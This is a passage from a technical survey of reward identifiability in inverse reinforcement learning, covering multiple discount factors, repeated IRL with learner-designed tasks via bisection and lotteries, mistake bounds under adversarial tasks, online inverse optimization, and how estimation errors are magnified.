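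If there is such an action a₀, the agent has no influence on u at any time. The expected value of u two steps ahead, after any action a, is

T_a h = T_a T_a₀ u = T_a₀ T_a u = T_a₀ h,

which does not depend on a. Repeating the argument covers every later step. On average, u behaves like an exogenous variable. The undetermined reward changes are combinations of u and its expected values one and two steps ahead, so their expected total is the same whatever the agent does, and this holds for any discount factor.

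An action that never changes the state commutes with every other action, so the corollary applies to any environment with such an action. It also applies to a grid without edges, where going up and then right leads to the same square as going right and then up. With walls, the order can matter, but Rolland and colleagues find that demonstrators with two different discount factors still allow generalization in their grid, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

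Their counterexample, with three states and two actions, shows that the condition cannot simply be dropped. Both actions lead to state 3 with the same probability (0.3 from state 1, 0.2 from state 2 and 0.5 from state 3), so the choice only affects how the remaining probability is divided between states 1 and 2. But state 1 leads to state 3 more often than state 2 does, so the choice matters a step later. Starting from state 1, the agent is in state 3 after two steps with probability 0.34 if it begins with the first action and 0.32 if it begins with the second. The rank is 4 for two discount factors and 8 for three, where generalization requires 7. The third discount factor therefore adds information, and in this case it identifies the reward up to a constant.

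### The reward itself, or reliable predictions

Researchers disagree about which of these goals to pursue. Rolland and colleagues argue for both. They point out that economists often study preferences themselves, and that doctors need a reward they can interpret. They add that analyzing a new policy, such as a Tobin tax on currency trades, requires knowing the reward.

The table above weakens this example, because one policy is enough to predict the response if the tax adds a known cost to each trade and nothing else changes. If the tax also changes how prices move, the analyst needs to know more about the reward.

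However, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) argue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity is not a problem if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same outcome in the intended use. They call the amount of ambiguity that does not affect a use its ambiguity tolerance. Shaping terms do not affect copying the demonstrator in the same environment, but explaining what the demonstrator wants tolerates very little ambiguity, because a shaping term can make a step toward a reward look rewarding in itself.

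Predicting behavior in new environments can fall anywhere between these, depending on which environments the learner includes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that correct behavior throughout even a small neighborhood of transition laws requires knowing the reward up to a constant. Their theorem doesn't cover a list of towns with different rainfall, because it relies on a neighborhood that includes laws under which the commuter's choice of transport slightly affects the rain. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether someone can say in advance where the reward will be used, which records of past behavior cannot settle.

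Recent work increasingly specifies the environments in which a learned reward should work. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if optimizing it under any law in the set loses at most ε of the true objective. Villin and colleagues look for the reward with the smallest worst-case loss over a finite set of available environments.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses behavior from one environment. It selects a single reward from those that fit by fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, much like fixing the reward of an anchor action. It then bounds the loss in a new environment from estimating that reward with limited data. The bound measures loss relative to the selected reward, so if the selection is wrong and the two environments' ambiguity spaces differ,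 even a perfect estimate can produce the wrong policy.

Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for environments outside their set, but it includes an error that more demonstrations from the set cannot remove. The error comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no environment in the set reveals.

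## Repeated inverse reinforcement learning with tasks chosen by the learner

In all the results so far, the learner did not choose the environments, discount factors and deadlines that it observed. A learner who can design the tasks can target the parts of the reward that it doesn't know yet. This helps most with a strictly optimal demonstrator, whose policy in any one environment yields only inequalities on the reward. By choosing each task based on the demonstrator's previous policies, the learner can tighten those inequalities until they determine the reward to any precision.

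### A shared reward and a task reward

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person who brings the same preferences to a series of different tasks. Over a working day, for example, the person might fetch coffee, drive to the office and deal with co-workers. Each task has its own goal, but the person always cares about their health, their finances and not breaking the law.

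A task consists of an environment and a task reward R, which is a known function of the state. The demonstrator also has its own reward θ*, which is the same in every task and unknown to the learner, and it behaves optimally for θ* + R. In one example, a self-driving car receives R for parallel parking, while θ* contains the principles of good driving, which are hard to write down. A car that maximized R alone might park successfully but box in the neighboring vehicles.

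All tasks share states, actions and a discount factor, but the transition law, the starting states and R can differ. Rewards depend only on the state, and the agent receives a state's reward on arriving there. As before, a policy's average reward is the average of θ*(s) + R(s) over states, weighted by η(s), the discounted share of time the policy spends in state s.

### Rewards that behave alike in every task

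As in the earlier settings, adding a constant to θ* never changes behavior. Proposition 1 of Amin and colleagues states that two rewards θ and θ′ have the same optimal policies in every task exactly when they differ by a constant, so no other ambiguity remains.

To prove it, they construct a task that separates any two rewards θ and θ′ whose difference is not constant. Let R = −θ′. A demonstrator with the reward θ′ then receives 0 everywhere, so every policy is optimal. A demonstrator with the reward θ receives θ − θ′, which is smaller in some state i than in some state j. Let the agent choose in state i between staying there and moving to state j, which it can never leave. Staying in i forever is optimal under θ′ but not under θ.

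Without task rewards, as in Amin and Singh's earlier paper, the scale of the reward also remains undetermined. Task rewards determine the scale because the demonstrator weighs θ* against rewards that the learner knows. Suppose state A is worth 0.4 more than state B to one agent, and 0.8 more to a second agent whose reward is twice as large. Without a task reward, both agents prefer A. If the task adds a reward of 0.6 in B, the first agent switches to B and the second stays with A.

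Task rewards also remove the exception for agents without preferences, because such an agent has to follow any task reward that favors one state even slightly.

### Asking every state the same question

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behavior is optimal, so the learner can pick a reference state and set its reward to 0. If the rewards of all other states then lie between −1 and 1, the learner can find them all to within ε in a number of tasks proportional to log(1/ε), however many states there are (Amin and colleagues, Theorem 1).

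The learner uses one environment and changes only R. In every state except the reference state, one action keeps the agent where it is and another takes it to the reference state, which it cannot leave. The agent starts in one of the other states, chosen uniformly at random, and R is always 0 in the reference state. An agent in state s therefore chooses between receiving θ*(s) + R(s) at every step and receiving 0 at every step. The learner concludes that θ*(s) is at least −R(s) if the agent stays and at most −R(s) if it leaves.

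For each state, the learner keeps a range of values that θ*(s) could still have, and sets R(s) to the negative of that range's midpoint. The agent's choice then halves the range. Because R can take a different value in every state, a single task halves the ranges for all states at once. The table shows this for two states, A and B, whose true rewards are 0.3 and −0.62.

| Task | R in A | Choice in A | Range for A | R in B | Choice in B | Range for B |
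|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | stay | 0 to 1 | 0 | leave | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | leave | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | leave | −1 to −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | stay | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 | stay | −0.75 to −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | leave | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.625 | stay | −0.625 to −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.313 | leave | 0.25 to 0.313 | 0.563 | leave | −0.625 to −0.563 |
| 6 | −0.281 | stay | 0.281 to 0.313 | 0.594 | leave | −0.625 to −0.594 |
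| 7 | −0.297 | stay | 0.297 to 0.313 | 0.609 | leave | −0.625 to −0.609 |

The learner's final estimates are the midpoints, 0.305 and −0.617. After n tasks each range has width 2/2ⁿ, so its midpoint is within 1/2ⁿ of the true reward. Six tasks guarantee an error of at most 0.016 and seven an error of at most 0.008, so seven tasks bring every state within 0.01. With 10,000 states, the learner still needs seven policies, but they contain about 70,000 answers. (If the learner knows only that the rewards lie between −1 and 1 before it subtracts the reference state's reward, the differences can be as large as 2, and the search takes one more task.)

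The learner doesn't need to know the discount factor, because each option gives a constant reward per step and the one with the higher reward is better for any γ. This avoids the errors that a wrong discount factor caused with two demonstrators.

Knowing the reward this precisely also limits the loss in any new task. If the learner's estimate of every state's reward is within ε of the truth, so is its estimate of each policy's average reward. The policy it estimates to be best therefore has an average reward at most 2ε below the optimum.

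If the demonstrator were soft-optimal with a known λ, one task would be enough in this environment, because the exact probabilities of staying determine a state-only reward. A strictly optimal demonstrator reveals only one yes-or-no answer per state in each task, so each additional binary digit of precision requires another task.

### Changing only the transitions

Amin and Singh had already solved the problem without task rewards, for a learner that can choose any transition law. Their algorithm needs only two actions and has two stages.

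The first stage finds the states with the highest and lowest rewards. The learner arranges the states in pairs, where one action keeps the agent in its current state and the other moves it to the other state in the pair. The agent stays in the better state and moves out of the worse one. A single environment contains all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and with d states the search takes about log₂ d rounds. The learner finds the worst state in the same way, and both searches can use the same environments because after the first round the candidates for best and worst are separate groups of states.

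In the second stage, the agent can no longer leave the best or the worst state once it gets there. In every other state s, one action keeps the agent in s and the other leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. The agent takes this gamble if its average reward is higher than the reward of s. The learner then bisects on p, again in all states at once.

For example, suppose the worst state has a reward of 2, the best has 7, and a third state has 3. The agent accepts the gamble at p = 1/2, where its average reward is 4.5, and at p = 1/4, where it is 3.25. It declines at 1/8 and 3/16 and accepts at 7/32 and 13/64. The learner concludes that the third state lies between 0.188 and 0.203 of the way from the worst to the best. The true figure is 0.2. The learner finds out where each state lies between the worst and the best, but not that their rewards are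 2 and 7.

The gamble also identifies the reward up to scale and shift. Suppose two rewards, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, agree on the best and worst states but give another state the values 0.3 and 0.4 respectively. With p = 0.35, an agent with the first reward takes the gamble and an agent with the second does not.

The number of environments grows as log(d/ε). With 100 states and ε = 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, the learner needs seven rounds of contests and six gambles if the two searches run in parallel. With a million states, it needs 20 rounds and the same six gambles. The contests are necessary because, without task rewards, the learner has to find two states to serve as the ends of its scale.

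### Measuring utility with lotteries

The second stage uses an old method for measuring how much a person values something. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed comparing an option with a lottery between a better and a worse one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. If this person is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability 3/4 and Amsterdam otherwise, Bangkok's value is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. As in Amin and Singh's result, the method determines values only up to a shift and a positive scale factor.

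In the lottery method, someone puts the choices to the person one at a time. In the inverse problem, the learner builds the lotteries into the environment and infers the answers from the agent's behavior, so it can measure many states at once. The version with task rewards is more like asking how much one would have to pay someone to stay where they are. The task reward at which the agent stops leaving state s is −θ*(s).

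### One fixed environment and any task reward

A learner with partial control over the tasks can choose R freely but cannot change the environment. Amin and colleagues show that what this learner can find out depends on how much the agent's choices affect which states it spends time in.

Suppose some weighted sum of the state shares η(s) is the same for every policy. Adding those weights to θ* changes every policy's value by the same amount, so behavior stays the same whatever R is. The learner therefore can't use task rewards to find out whether the commuter from the earlier example likes rain. If all policies have the same state shares, as in an environment that the agent doesn't control, the learner finds out nothing about θ*.

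The spread score measures how far an environment is from this situation. It uses a matrix in which each column lists one policy's state shares, leaving out the reference state, with the average column subtracted from every column. The spread is the d-th largest singular value of this matrix, where d is the number of states besides the reference state. A singular value measures how much the columns vary along one direction, so the spread describes the direction in which the agent has least control. If the spread is zero, the agent has no control in some direction, and the learner can never learn that part of the reward.

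If an agent starts in the reference state and can stay there, move to A forever or move to B forever, the columns are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the spread is 0.58. If chance determined where the agent spent nine tenths of its time, regardless of its actions, the spread and the differences between the columns would both shrink by a factor of ten.

Theorem 4 of Amin and colleagues applies to a demonstrator who steps in only when the learner's own policy loses more than ε. If the spread is positive, then after a number of demonstrations of order d² log(d/ε), the learner's estimate can be within

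ε √((K − 1)/2) / spread

of θ* in every state, where K is the number of policies in the matrix. In the example, K is 3, so the guaranteed error is 1.7ε for the agent with full control and 17ε for the one with a tenth of it.

The proof uses the task reward R = −c, where c is the learner's current estimate of θ*. If c were right, the sum θ* + R would be zero in every state and all policies would be equally good. If c is wrong by more than the bound, some pair of policies differ in value by more than ε. When the learner follows the worse policy, the demonstrator corrects it, and the correction rules out some of the rewards that were still possible. The number of such corrections is limited, even when the learner doesn't choose the tasks.

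One weakness is that all policies look equally good to the learner at that point, so it doesn't know which ones the demonstrator would correct. The theorem establishes only that a suitable sequence of choices exists.

The bound can also be very loose. K is the number of policies, and an environment with ten states and four actions has more than a million deterministic policies. The theorem still holds for any subset of the columns, so the learner can use a small and varied set. The stay-or-leave environment of Theorem 1 is also fixed, with only R changing. With 100 states, the constants in the proofs give a bound of about 260,000 demonstrations for an accuracy of 0.01, while bisection needs seven.

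Theorem 4 is more useful for determining whether a learner can identify the reward at all. If the agent can arrive in every state, the spread is positive exactly when every non-constant function of the state has an expected next value that depends on the action in at least one state. To see one direction, let u be a non-constant function whose expected next value from each state s is h(s) under every action. The reward u − γh then gives every policy that starts in s the same total, h(s), because the later terms cancel as they do in potential-based shaping.

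This is the condition under which one soft-optimal policy determines a state-only reward and two discount factors are enough to determine a reward that depends on the action. So by varying the task reward, a learner can find out as much about a strict optimizer's reward as it could about a soft optimizer's reward from a single exact policy.

### Whether anyone could run these experiments

Amin and Singh acknowledge that a learner can't realistically change the agent's environment in arbitrary ways. An experimenter can add walls to a mouse's maze but can't let the mouse get from a bottom corner to a top corner in one step. They therefore also study a learner who greedily picks the most informative environment from a limited set.

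Later work relaxes the assumptions further, but its guarantees are weaker or rest on different assumptions. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the learner chooses from a set of feasible environments and sees a single trajectory in each, but the paper does not bound how many trajectories the learner will need. Villin and colleagues prove such a bound for a finite set of environments, assuming a soft-optimal demonstrator and a reward that is linear in known features.

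Theorem 1 requires less in this respect because its environment never changes. The learner only needs a way for the agent to stay in each state and a way to reach one common state from every other state.

**Bisection assumes that the demonstrator never errs.** It cannot correct a wrong answer. Suppose the agent in the table mistakenly stays in A in the second task. The learner then places θ*(A) between 0.5 and 1, and after five more correct answers it estimates 0.508 instead of 0.305. The agent leaves A in each of the remaining tasks, so nothing contradicts this estimate.

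Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, show that if each answer in a binary search is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the search needs about 1.88 times as many questions as an error-free search, plus a number that grows with log(1/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of ending up in the wrong place. For seven binary digits, the first part is about 13 questions.

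The second part makes the number of states matter again, because the learner aims to be right about all of them at once. A 95% chance of this takes about 9 further questions per state with 100 states and about 19 with a million. These figures are rough, since the formula is exact only in the limit of long searches and gives averages. It also assumes the same error rate for every question, but a soft-optimal agent errs most often when two options are nearly equal, and bisection moves toward those choices.

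Systematic errors are harder to deal with, because repeating a question doesn't average them out. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured how 97 students valued several states of imperfect health. The students chose between 20 more years in such a state and a gamble that gave either 20 years in full health or immediate death. A bisection with four choices located the probability at which they were indifferent.

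The students' answers valued one mild condition at 0.75 on average, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Lipman and colleagues also measured how much more heavily each student weighed losses than gains, and how much each one distorted probabilities. Correcting for both lowered the value to 0.506. This value is also uncertain, because the correction relies on an assumption about which outcome the students treated as their starting point. But a learner that assumed the students were strict optimizers would have accepted 0.75 with no sign that anything was wrong.

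Twenty-nine of the students gave one condition a lower value than another that was at least as bad in every respect. Theorem 1 involves no gambles, so distorted probabilities cannot bias it, but weighing losses more heavily than gains still could.

**Complete policies.** Each of the seven demonstrations shows what the agent does from every starting state. Amin and colleagues need slightly less than a complete policy, only the expected share of time the agent spends in each state, but that is still an average over many runs. A single recorded run shows what the agent does from one starting state. With 100 states, a learner who can choose the starting point needs 99 runs per task, or 693 in all. If the starting point is random, covering every state takes about 510 runs per task on average. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the number of states, although the number of tasks doesn't.

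The demonstrator must also treat the artificial task reward R as real and add it to its own reward at face value. For example, a driver who receives points for parking badly must value those points as much as the learner assumes. If the driver values each point at half its nominal worth, every inferred reward will be twice as large as it should be, and the driver's choices will still look consistent.

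The reward must also not depend on the action. Suppose leaving a state reduces the agent's reward once by 0.2. With γ = 0.9, the agent stays even when it loses up to 0.02 per step by doing so, so the learner overestimates every state's reward by 0.02. With γ = 0.5, the error is 0.1. The error depends on the discount factor, which otherwise has no effect on this method.

Finally, in the stay-or-leave task, the agent compares staying in one state forever with staying in another forever. Someone who likes a café may not want to spend the rest of their life there. A reward that depends only on the current state can't represent this preference, because it gives the thousandth hour in the café the same value as the first.

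## Repeated inverse reinforcement learning when the learner does not choose the tasks

A learner that works for someone usually cannot choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues study this case in a second protocol, in which tasks can arrive in any order. An adversary who sees everything the learner has done so far may pick each task to make the learner fail. The demonstrator still optimizes θ* + R, its own unknown reward plus the known task reward.

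In each task, the learner first proposes a policy. The policy's loss is the best policy's average reward minus its own. If the loss is at most a tolerance ε, the demonstrator shows nothing. If it is larger, the learner has made a mistake, and the demonstrator shows the best policy. The learner sees only whether the loss exceeded ε, not its size.

### Why count mistakes

No algorithm is guaranteed to identify θ* under this protocol, because the tasks may not provide enough information. If every task has the same environment and no task reward, the demonstrator can only repeat the same policy, and the reward stays as ambiguous as in ordinary IRL. But the learner doesn't need to identify the reward in this case, because it can copy the first demonstration in all later tasks.

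Amin and colleagues therefore ask how often the learner will surprise the demonstrator with a policy that loses more than ε. The learner gains little information from a task that resembles earlier ones, but it probably already knows how to behave there. It may make a mistake on an unfamiliar task, but the demonstration that follows rules out some of the remaining candidates for θ*, so the number of mistakes can be bounded even over an unlimited number of tasks.

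### Policies as vectors

Let η list the state shares of the learner's policy, as before, and η* those of the best policy. The loss is

(θ* + R) · (η* − η),

where the dot means multiplying state by state and adding up. Each task thus offers the learner a set of vectors, one for each policy, and the learner should choose the one with the largest product with θ* + R.

The mistake bound depends on the length d of the vectors, not on the number of policies. Here d is the number of states, not counting the reference state. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, d is the number of features instead.

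Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, apply the same idea to rewards that depend on a known context, such as a patient's age and weight. The unknowns are then one coefficient for each pair of a context variable and a state feature.

### Cutting through the center

The learner starts with all rewards between −1 and 1, which form a cube in d dimensions, and encloses the cube in an ellipsoid. It then repeats three steps:

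1. It takes the center c of the ellipsoid as its estimate of θ* and proposes the policy that is best for c + R.
2. After a mistake, it cuts the ellipsoid in half through c and keeps the half that contains θ*.
3. It encloses that half in the smallest possible ellipsoid, whose center is the new estimate.

The demonstration tells the learner which half to keep. The mistake means that (θ* + R) · (η* − η) is greater than ε. The learner chose its policy because it was best for c + R, so (c + R) · (η* − η) is at most 0. Subtracting the second from the first removes R and leaves

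(θ* − c) · (η* − η) > ε.

For example, suppose the agent starts in the reference state and can either stay there or move permanently to A or B. The true rewards are 0.3 in A and −0.62 in B, and ε is 0.01.

| Task | R in A and B | Estimate for A and B | Learner's choice | Best choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | B (a tie) | A | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5 | 0.333, −0.333 | A | A | 0 |
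| 3 | −0.2, 0.5 | 0.333, −0.333 | B | A | 0.22 |
| 4 | −0.4, 0 | 0.556, −0.556 | A | stay | 0.10 |
| 5 | | 0.087, −0.930 | | | |

The estimate is further from the true rewards after the third mistake than after the first. But each mistake shrinks the area of the ellipse by 23%, and the proof relies only on this shrinkage.

By a standard result about ellipsoids, a cut through the center in d dimensions multiplies the volume by at most exp(−1/(2(d + 1))). With d = 10, the volume falls by at least 4.4% per mistake.

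The volume cannot fall below that of a ball of radius ε/4. Any reward θ that a cut removes has (θ − c) · (η* − η) < 0, so (θ* − θ) · (η* − η) is greater than ε. The entries of η* add up to at most 1, as do those of η, so θ must differ from θ* by more than ε/2 in some state. Cuts therefore never remove a reward that is within ε/2 of θ* in every state. Within the cube, the set of these rewards contains a ball of radius ε/4, even if θ* is at a corner.

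The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, so the volume can shrink by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)ᵈ. Dividing the logarithm of this factor by the smallest reduction per mistake gives Theorem 2 of Amin and colleagues:

number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the learner makes at most 1,571 mistakes, however many tasks it faces. Making ε a thousand times smaller only about doubles this limit, but doubling d roughly quadruples it.

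### The price of not choosing

With bisection, a learner that chooses its tasks needs only eight demonstrations to keep every later loss below 0.01, whatever d is. The large bound above is only partly due to the ellipsoid algorithm, because Theorem 3 of Amin and colleagues shows that an adversarial sequence of tasks can force any algorithm to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

The adversary in the proof runs the bisection itself. It draws each reward at random between −1 and 1, then uses each task to test one state j by letting the agent stay in the reference state or move to j forever. In the first round of d tasks, R is 0, so the learner must guess the sign of each reward and gets about half of them wrong.

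In the next round, the adversary chooses R so that the remaining range for each θ*(j) + R(j) is centered on 0, and the learner guesses again. The ranges halve each round. Until the ranges are nearly as small as ε, the learner has at least a one in four chance of a mistake in each task. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the proof gives five rounds and at least 12.5 mistakes on average, even if the learner randomizes.

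Both kinds of bisection need about log₂(1/ε) answers per state. A learner that designs the environment gets one answer about every state from each demonstration, whereas the adversary asks about one state at a time and makes the learner commit before it sees the answer.

### Fewer mistakes with better cuts

The ellipsoid bound grows with d², while the lower bound grows only with d, and later methods close this gap. Much of the ellipsoid algorithm's inefficiency comes from enclosing the half that remains after each cut in a new ellipsoid, which brings back rewards that the cut had ruled out.

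Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, avoid this by keeping the exact set of possible preferences. They consider a map service that suggests a route and then observes which route the user takes. Their learner enlarges the set slightly and uses its center of gravity. Grünbaum proved that any cut through the center of gravity of a convex set removes at least 1/e (about 37%) of the set's volume, in any number of dimensions.

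The enlargement is necessary because the map service receives the user's choice even when its suggestion was almost as good, so the set can become arbitrarily thin. Under the protocol of Amin and colleagues, the demonstrator steps in only when the loss exceeds ε, so the rewards near θ* always stay in the set and the learner can use the center of gravity without enlarging the set. With Grünbaum's theorem, the earlier proof gives a bound of 2.2 d ln(4/ε) mistakes, or 130 in the example.

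Voting lowers the limit further, to order log N mistakes, if the learner knows that the true reward is one of N candidates, as *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) extends this approach to continuous sets of rewards by covering them with finite lists of candidates.

A simple version of the vote works here. The learner starts with a grid of candidate rewards, with 4/ε values per state. Each candidate counts as a vote for every policy that would lose at most ε/2 if that candidate were the true reward, and the learner proposes the policy with the most votes. After a mistake, the learner keeps only the candidates that counted for the demonstrator's policy and not for the proposed one. The proposed policy had at least as many votes as the demonstrator's, so at most half of the candidates remain.

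The learner never eliminates the candidate nearest to θ*, because that candidate's loss estimates are off by at most ε/2. With N candidates, the learner therefore makes at most log₂ N = d log₂(4/ε) mistakes, or 86 in the example, which is the same order as the lower bound. But the learner must track about 10²⁶ candidates, and the winning policy may not be optimal for any single reward, so the learner may have no estimate of θ* that explains its choice.

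### Limiting the total loss

Online inverse linear optimization, a related line of work, bounds the sum of all losses instead of the number of large ones. In every task, the learner proposes an option and then sees which one the expert chooses. Until 2026, the known bounds grew either with the number of tasks or exponentially with d, unless researchers made further assumptions about the options.

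In August 2026, Dewasurendra's vote gave the first limit of order d for arbitrary options, but it requires a very large amount of computation. A month later, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reached the same order with an efficient algorithm in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found their main result from a single prompt, and the researchers verified the proofs.

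*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) then lowered the order to √d, the best possible, but its method does not have a practical running time. In October, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) achieved √d in polynomial time. Its total loss stays below 13√d if the reward vector and the options all have length at most 1.

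Gupta and colleagues' algorithm keeps a single estimate of the reward and never rules out a reward. After each correction, it moves the estimate, with long steps in directions that earlier corrections have not explored and short steps in the others. Earlier versions of the algorithm shortened the steps permanently. This one restores the longer step in a direction once the estimate has moved far enough from the point where the step was shortened.

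In the setting of Amin and colleagues, θ* can have length √d, so the limit on the total loss becomes about 12.75d, and the learner can make at most about 12.75d/ε mistakes with a loss above ε. The table compares this with the other limits at ε = 0.01.

| Method | Limit for d = 10 | Limit for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid (Amin and colleagues) | 1,571 | 18.9 million |
| Center of gravity | 130 | 13,100 |
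| Vote over a grid | 86 | 8,600 |
| Moving estimate (Gupta and colleagues) | 12,750 | 1.3 million |
| Average that an adversary can force on any learner | at least 12.5 | at least 1,250 |

The center of gravity and the vote have the best limits on mistakes but need the most computation. Of the two methods that need less, the ellipsoid has the better limit up to about 80 states, and the moving estimate has the better limit beyond that. These are worst-case limits, so they do not show which method would make fewer mistakes on ordinary tasks.

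A learner with finite total loss can still make infinitely many tiny mistakes, because an adversary can keep offering options that are closer and closer in value. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) shows that when the options are solutions of integer programs and the best one is always unique, the total number of mistakes, however small, has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the number of tasks.

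### When no further mistake is possible

The mistake bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but not when it makes them. An adversary can present a million familiar tasks and then one that exposes an error in the learner's estimate of a reward that had not mattered in earlier tasks. A long period without mistakes therefore doesn't show that the learner knows θ*.

Proposition 2 of Amin and colleagues shows that once no task could cause another mistake, however the learner breaks ties, the center c of the ellipsoid is within ε of θ* in every state. The proof again uses the task reward R = −c, which makes all policies look equally good to the learner. If the estimate for some state j were off by more than ε, the learner could make a mistake in choosing between staying in the reference state and moving to j and staying there.

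At this point the demonstrator could stop supervising. But the learner can't make sure it reaches this point, because it doesn't choose the tasks, and it usually can't tell when it has. It can be certain only if it has made as many mistakes as the bound allows.

### Learning from single runs

So far the demonstrator has judged whole policies and shown how much time the best policy spends in each state. Amin and colleagues also study a demonstrator who watches a single run of the learner's policy and responds with a single run of its own.

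The total reward of one run depends partly on luck, so the demonstrator cannot use it to judge the policy and checks each action instead. An action is an error if taking it and then behaving optimally is worth over ε less than behaving optimally from the same state. If the learner makes such an error, its policy also loses more than ε from that state, because its later actions can be no better than optimal.

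The demonstrator must then start its own run from the state where the error occurred. If it restarted the task, it might never reach that state, and its run could make the learner's behavior look better than it was. Suppose the learner errs only in a room full of treasure that it reaches by luck one time in ten. Whenever the demonstrator notices the error, the learner has already earned a very high reward, and a fresh run by the demonstrator would usually earn less.

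Even a run from the right state is a noisy sample of the demonstrator's behavior, so a cut based on that run alone could remove θ*. The learner therefore collects a batch of errors, averages the demonstrated runs and the state shares of its own policies over the batch, and makes one cut. The average of n runs has a random error of order 1/√n. This error must be smaller than ε, so each batch needs on the order of 1/ε² errors.

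The number of cuts stays of order d² log(d/ε), so with high probability the total number of mistakes is of order d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, the factor 1/ε² is 10,000. The learner keeps the same estimate while it fills a batch, so if the same task keeps coming back, it can repeat the same error thousands of times before changing its behavior.

### Imperfect demonstrators

The ellipsoid algorithm works even if the demonstrator is not optimal, because the proof requires only that the demonstrated policy be better than the learner's by more than ε. Cai and colleagues similarly note that their algorithm only needs the expert to do at least as well as the learner in each task. The limit then applies to the learner's loss relative to the expert's behavior.

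The ellipsoid algorithm can fail if the demonstrator corrects a policy that was better than the demonstrator's own, because the cut may then remove θ*. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, November 2026) proves an upper bound that allows for such errors. If the reward vector and the options have length at most 1, and the demonstrated choices fall short of the best ones by D in total, the learner's total loss relative to the demonstrated choices is at most of order √d + d^(1/4)√D. The learner does not need to know D in advance. The bound tolerates occasional bad demonstrations, but if the demonstrator errs at a constant rate, both D and the bound grow indefinitely.

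## Finite demonstrations and estimated dynamics

In practice, a learner must estimate each policy from a finite number of observed choices, and it often has to estimate the transition law as well. The rank condition does not show how precise these estimates must be. Two pairs of environments can both satisfy it even when one requires a thousand times as many observed choices as the other.

### Telling two similar policies apart

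In the two-state world where "stay" slips with probability q = 0.01, the two policies identify the reward in theory. But the demonstrators choose "stay" in state 1 with probabilities 0.7939 and 0.7929. After 10,000 observed choices in state 1, an estimate of either probability has a standard error of 0.004, four times the difference between them.

The slip lowers the log-odds of staying in state 1 by 0.0058 and raises the log-odds of staying in state 2 by the same amount. If the learner sees n choices by each demonstrator in each state and combines the two states, its estimate of this shift has a standard error of about 2.2/√n. The shift reaches twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, when n is about 590,000, or 2.3 million choices in all.

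That many choices are only enough to show that the policies differ. The estimate of how much more state 1 is worth than state 2 could be anywhere from zero to twice the true difference. At the low end, the inferred reward is almost log π, which only restates the observed behavior. Estimating the difference to within 10% takes a hundred times as many choices.

| Slip probability q | Shift in log-odds | Choices per state and demonstrator to detect the shift | Choices to find the value difference to within 10% |
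|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.218 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 6,500 | 650,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0058 | 590,000 | 59 million |

### How the equations magnify errors

With estimated policies, the linear equations for the two value functions usually contradict each other slightly. Rolland and colleagues therefore compute the least-squares solution, which comes closest to satisfying all of them. (Their formula inverts a matrix that has no inverse, because the constant is undetermined, so the learner must first fix the value of one state.)

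Each singular value of the stacked matrix is the factor by which the matrix scales one combination of value functions. To recover that combination, the learner divides by this factor, which magnifies the errors in its estimated policies when the factor is small. The smallest singular value is always 0 and corresponds to the constant. The second smallest is positive exactly when the rank condition holds. In the two-state world it is 0.32 for q = 0.5 and 0.0067 for q = 0.01, so errors can grow by a factor of up to about 3 in the first case and about 150 in the second.

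Cao and colleagues make the same point in a remark on their theorem about two demonstrators. The stability of the result depends mainly on the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest, and this ratio should not be too large. It is 8 for q = 0.5 and 334 for q = 0.01.

### Checking the rank with estimated transitions

A learner that estimates the transition laws can't rely on the rank of the estimated matrix. Suppose "stay" slips with probability 0.5 in both environments, so the second demonstrator adds no information. The learner might estimate these probabilities from samples as 0.502 and 0.497. The estimated matrix then has rank 3, and the learner would wrongly conclude that it can identify the reward. Sampling errors can also make the weather seem to depend slightly on the agent's actions.

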